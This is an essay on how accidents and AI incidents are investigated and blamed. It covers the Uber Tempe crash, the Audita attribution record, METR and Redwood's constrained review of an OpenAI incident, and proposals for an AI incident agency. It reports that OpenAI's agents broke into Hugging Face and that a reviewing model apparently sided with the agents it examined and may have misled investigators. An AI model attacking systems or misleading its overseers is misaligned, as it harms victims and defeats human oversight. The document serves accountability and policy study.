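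But one of his criticisms of Uber also looks like hindsight. He faults the company for testing with a sport utility vehicle, a choice that seems important now mainly because a pedestrian died. His reason is that, by the estimates he cites, such vehicles are 50 to 340 per cent more likely than ordinary cars to kill a pedestrian they hit.

Green is more persuasive about the warnings Uber had before the crash. One of its engineers had raised concerns a few days earlier, and the company had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. These warnings are a fairer basis for judging managers because they show what the company could have known at the time.

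Investigators must also decide how far up the hierarchy to look for causes. In a 2019 law review article, *The Wild, Wild West*, DeArman traces the causes of the crash up to Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had invited Uber to test there without publicly gauging support or properly assessing the risks to residents. Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests and called the crash an "unquestionable failure" to put public safety first, but he traced the causes only as far as Uber.

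A search for causes could continue past Ducey to the voters who wanted jobs. When the aim is to learn from the accident, a sensible rule is to stop once nobody who will act on the report could change the next cause up. A court stops at conduct that breached the defendant's duty, so two honest inquiries into the same accident can end at different levels.

### "The system failed" as an excuse

Systemic language can be convenient for an organisation. A hospital that announces "the system failed" sounds free of blame without admitting anything about its executives.

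DeArman lists changes that Uber announced in November 2018, after the Tempe crash, such as limiting operators to four hours a day behind the wheel and protecting staff from retaliation for reporting safety concerns. Each change implies a weakness in the earlier arrangements, but a list of improvements doesn't show who approved those arrangements or why.

Readers can test a systemic report by comparing how it treats people at different levels. A report that describes the pharmacist's beliefs minute by minute but attributes the executives' decision to "cost pressures" has protected the executives.

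### Who answered for the Tempe crash?

In June 2018 the Tempe police reported that the crash would not have happened if the operator had been watching the road. They sent the case to the Maricopa County Attorney for possible charges, including manslaughter. That office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), so the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, took over the decision on charges.

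On 4 March, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further reasons, so it is unclear whether she thought Uber had committed no crime or only that she could not prove one. She returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about the operator.

Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, adds that her felony could become a misdemeanour if she completes the probation. Uber had quickly settled with Elaine Herzberg's family.

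The NTSB adopted its findings about Uber's safety culture eight months after Polk's decision, so they played no part in it. They were available when prosecutors charged the operator, but did not settle whether she was guilty. A criminal court compares one defendant's conduct with the definition of an offence, and other people's failures are not usually an excuse. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and the operator's conduct could have been one even though Uber had also failed to supervise her.

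The same findings would not have been enough to convict Uber. An inadequate safety culture is not itself a crime, even when it causes a crash, so prosecutors would have had to connect it to criminal conduct by people acting for the company.

The NTSB's ranking of the causes did not settle the matter either. Green suspects that the board uses "probable cause" for whatever happened last before an accident. He compares this with NHTSA's well-known figure that human error was involved in 94 per cent of crashes, which counts crashes that the driver had the last chance to avoid. NHTSA explains in the fine print that the figure does not assign fault, but few readers get that far. "Probable cause" can mislead people in the same way.

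Green thinks prosecutors should not have charged the operator, because nobody could watch the same dull road attentively for 73 laps. Monotony is a better explanation for her mind wandering than for a television show that began before the car reached a public road. The charge was defensible, but the result was lopsided because she was the only one convicted, although the NTSB had traced the crash partly to her employer.

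Although she could have prevented the crash, she was a moral crumple zone in one respect, because she absorbed all the criminal blame.

Her guilty plea to endangerment doesn't explain her conduct. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly putting someone at risk, which requires awareness of the risk. The NTSB attributed her conduct to complacency, which suggests almost the opposite, that the risk had stopped seeming real to her. Defendants often plead guilty to avoid something worse, so the plea is poor evidence of what she believed in the car.

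### Why keep learning separate from liability?

People speak more openly to investigators who cannot use their words against them. A just culture in software companies has the same rationale. In aviation and other transport, US law provides a version of this protection by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976, as Aleksandar Bauranov explains in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026).

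The law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits but not in criminal trials, so the operator in Tempe had good reason to be careful about what she told investigators. The car's records contradicted the account she gave the NTSB. If she had known that prosecutors would never see her answers, she might have explained why she felt safe looking away.

Separating the safety investigation from the criminal one need not let anyone escape punishment, because the police can collect their own evidence. In Tempe, they obtained a warrant for the operator's phones and got her viewing records from the streaming service Hulu. The main drawbacks are duplicated work and some unfairness to families, whose lawyers may be unable to use the most candid account of the accident.

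### One record for both purposes

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a single record that an operator could use to decide what to fix, and that insurers, regulators and courts could use to decide who was responsible. They designed it for groups of AI agents and robots, including their human supervisors. It works in three steps:

1. Whoever issues a command signs it and lists the earlier messages that prompted it. The system seals these messages into a record that the vendor, the operator, the insurer and the regulator can all check, and that none of them can secretly change.
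2. After an accident, the software sets aside any command whose effects never reached the outcome.
3. It then reruns the incident with the remaining commands changed, to see whether the harm still happens, and grades each cause.

The grade is 1 ÷ (X + W), where X is the number of commands that must all change to prevent the harm, and W is the number of other commands that must be kept as they were in the test. A command scores 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the harm. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, both must change, and each scores ½. Omissions also count, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.

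Responsibility is not a fixed quantity, so these grades need not add up to 1. If either the alert or the source note would have stopped the overdose on its own, the safety committee and the vendor would both score 1.

Audita reports its results under the four headings of negligence law: duty, breach, causation and harm. It can therefore show that somebody breached a duty but that the breach did not cause the harm. For example, the hospital's executives might have had a duty to keep a second checker. If a second checker would have approved the same draft from the same screen, breaching that duty did not cause the overdose.

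In tests on AI systems solving maths problems, Audita made about a third as many errors in assigning responsibility as an AI judge did. In cases modelled on real robot accidents, it identified the responsibility that Du and Chen had built into the cases, and it assigned none for genuine accidents.

Those are good results for commands between machines, but Audita would miss most of an organisation's decisions. Du and Chen acknowledge that it cannot detect any influence outside the record. The record would contain the pharmacist's approval but probably not the budget meeting that removed the second checker. Audita could replay the drafting software, but not the pharmacist's decision. People might also settle awkward questions by phone if they knew that insurers would read every message.

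Under Audita, someone is also culpable only if they broke a duty on its register, so whoever writes the register has a lot of power over who can be found culpable. Suppose the register required the pharmacist to approve only correct orders but did not require the vendor to show the source note. An Audita analysis could then show the pharmacist to be culpable but not the vendor, which would give formal backing to a moral crumple zone. Du and Chen sensibly offer the results as an input to human and legal judgement, not a substitute for it.

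### Six days at OpenAI

Investigators need access to evidence, whatever method they use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also gave access to METR and Redwood Research, who set out the terms of that access in their August 2026 report.

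OpenAI first offered two days on site, then invited the researchers back twice, for six days in all. It chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July 2026. They agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

METR had recently asked for far more than this. In July it urged AI companies to keep track of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. It had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry. The table compares the access METR wants, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what it got at OpenAI:

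| What METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and the data |
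| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |

Access to the transcripts was an achievement, since few companies have shown outsiders so much of their models' raw reasoning. But the researchers had too little time to read them all, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

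OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

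METR and Redwood admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. This disclosure is useful to readers, but it also shows the weakness of an arrangement in which investigators need the company's goodwill for their next case.

Singh concludes that outside evaluators need enough time to check the evidence, a remit that covers the company's decisions, and access that is protected when a company dislikes their conclusions. The remit matters most for examining the overseers' actions. Under the agreed terms, the researchers could explain why an agent joined the attack but not why the on-call staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

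METR's own proposal would only partly fill that gap. It includes interviewing staff and asking which safeguards were on, but its search for root causes leads mainly to the model's training. An investigator could follow it closely without asking whether a deadline had made anyone reluctant to stop a test.

### An NTSB for AI?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, want Congress to create a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents without a company's permission. They argue that no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) summarises their plan, which they model on the NTSB. The body could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, the law would set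 clear triggers for an investigation, limit each one to the incident and keep some information confidential.

Arnold has also said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI, and wants mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate.

The Tempe crash offers some support for the plan. The NTSB obtained Uber's staffing history, disciplinary records and safety procedures, the kind of evidence about a company's decisions that was out of scope at OpenAI. Yet the board ranked the operator first among the causes. Legal powers can give investigators access to evidence about managers' decisions, but they do not determine how much weight investigators give those decisions.

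### Learning from another company's crash

After hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi started to pull over and dragged her. Bauranov points out that eight months later a Waymo robotaxi hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. In both cases the car kept moving when it should have stayed still. He thinks the whole industry should have learned from Cruise, as airlines did after Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009. Airlines around the world then had to train pilots to handle stalls at high altitude, and Airbus replaced the speed sensors on two types of aircraft.

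He proposes four changes to American regulation:

- NHTSA would write a common set of categories for incidents.
- When one company's vehicles showed a dangerous behaviour, NHTSA could order every company to test for it, fix it and prove the fix by a deadline.
- Companies would report close calls as well as crashes. Bauranov also notes that they have no confidential, non-punitive way to share near misses.
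- Independent analysts would publish studies of the most significant incidents.

The second change is the most valuable, because an ordinary recall covers only the company whose vehicles have the defect. It should also be practical, since few companies run robotaxis and Waymo alone provides more than 95 per cent of American robotaxi rides. However, Issues in Science and Technology also reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, so the agency might struggle to check that companies had complied.

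Bauranov probably gives shared learning too much credit for aviation's safety record, since engines, radar and navigation also improved. His orders would concern what a vehicle does, such as moving after a collision. A company could fix that behaviour without finding out why its managers had approved it. If the common categories also described only vehicles, they would hide the managers' role, as the classification of Chinese road crashes did.

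### What must an incident report explain?

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A report must give the date, why the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, requires the first three. Neither list includes causes, so a developer could comply without mentioning any overseer, manager or deadline that contributed to the incident.

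Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and to provide a root cause analysis. But the code describes that analysis in terms of the model's outputs and the factors that led to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A company could report that its monitoring was not running but not say who had decided to go ahead anyway. Regulators could close much of this gap by asking who had the authority to stop the activity, what they knew at the time, and why continuing seemed reasonable.
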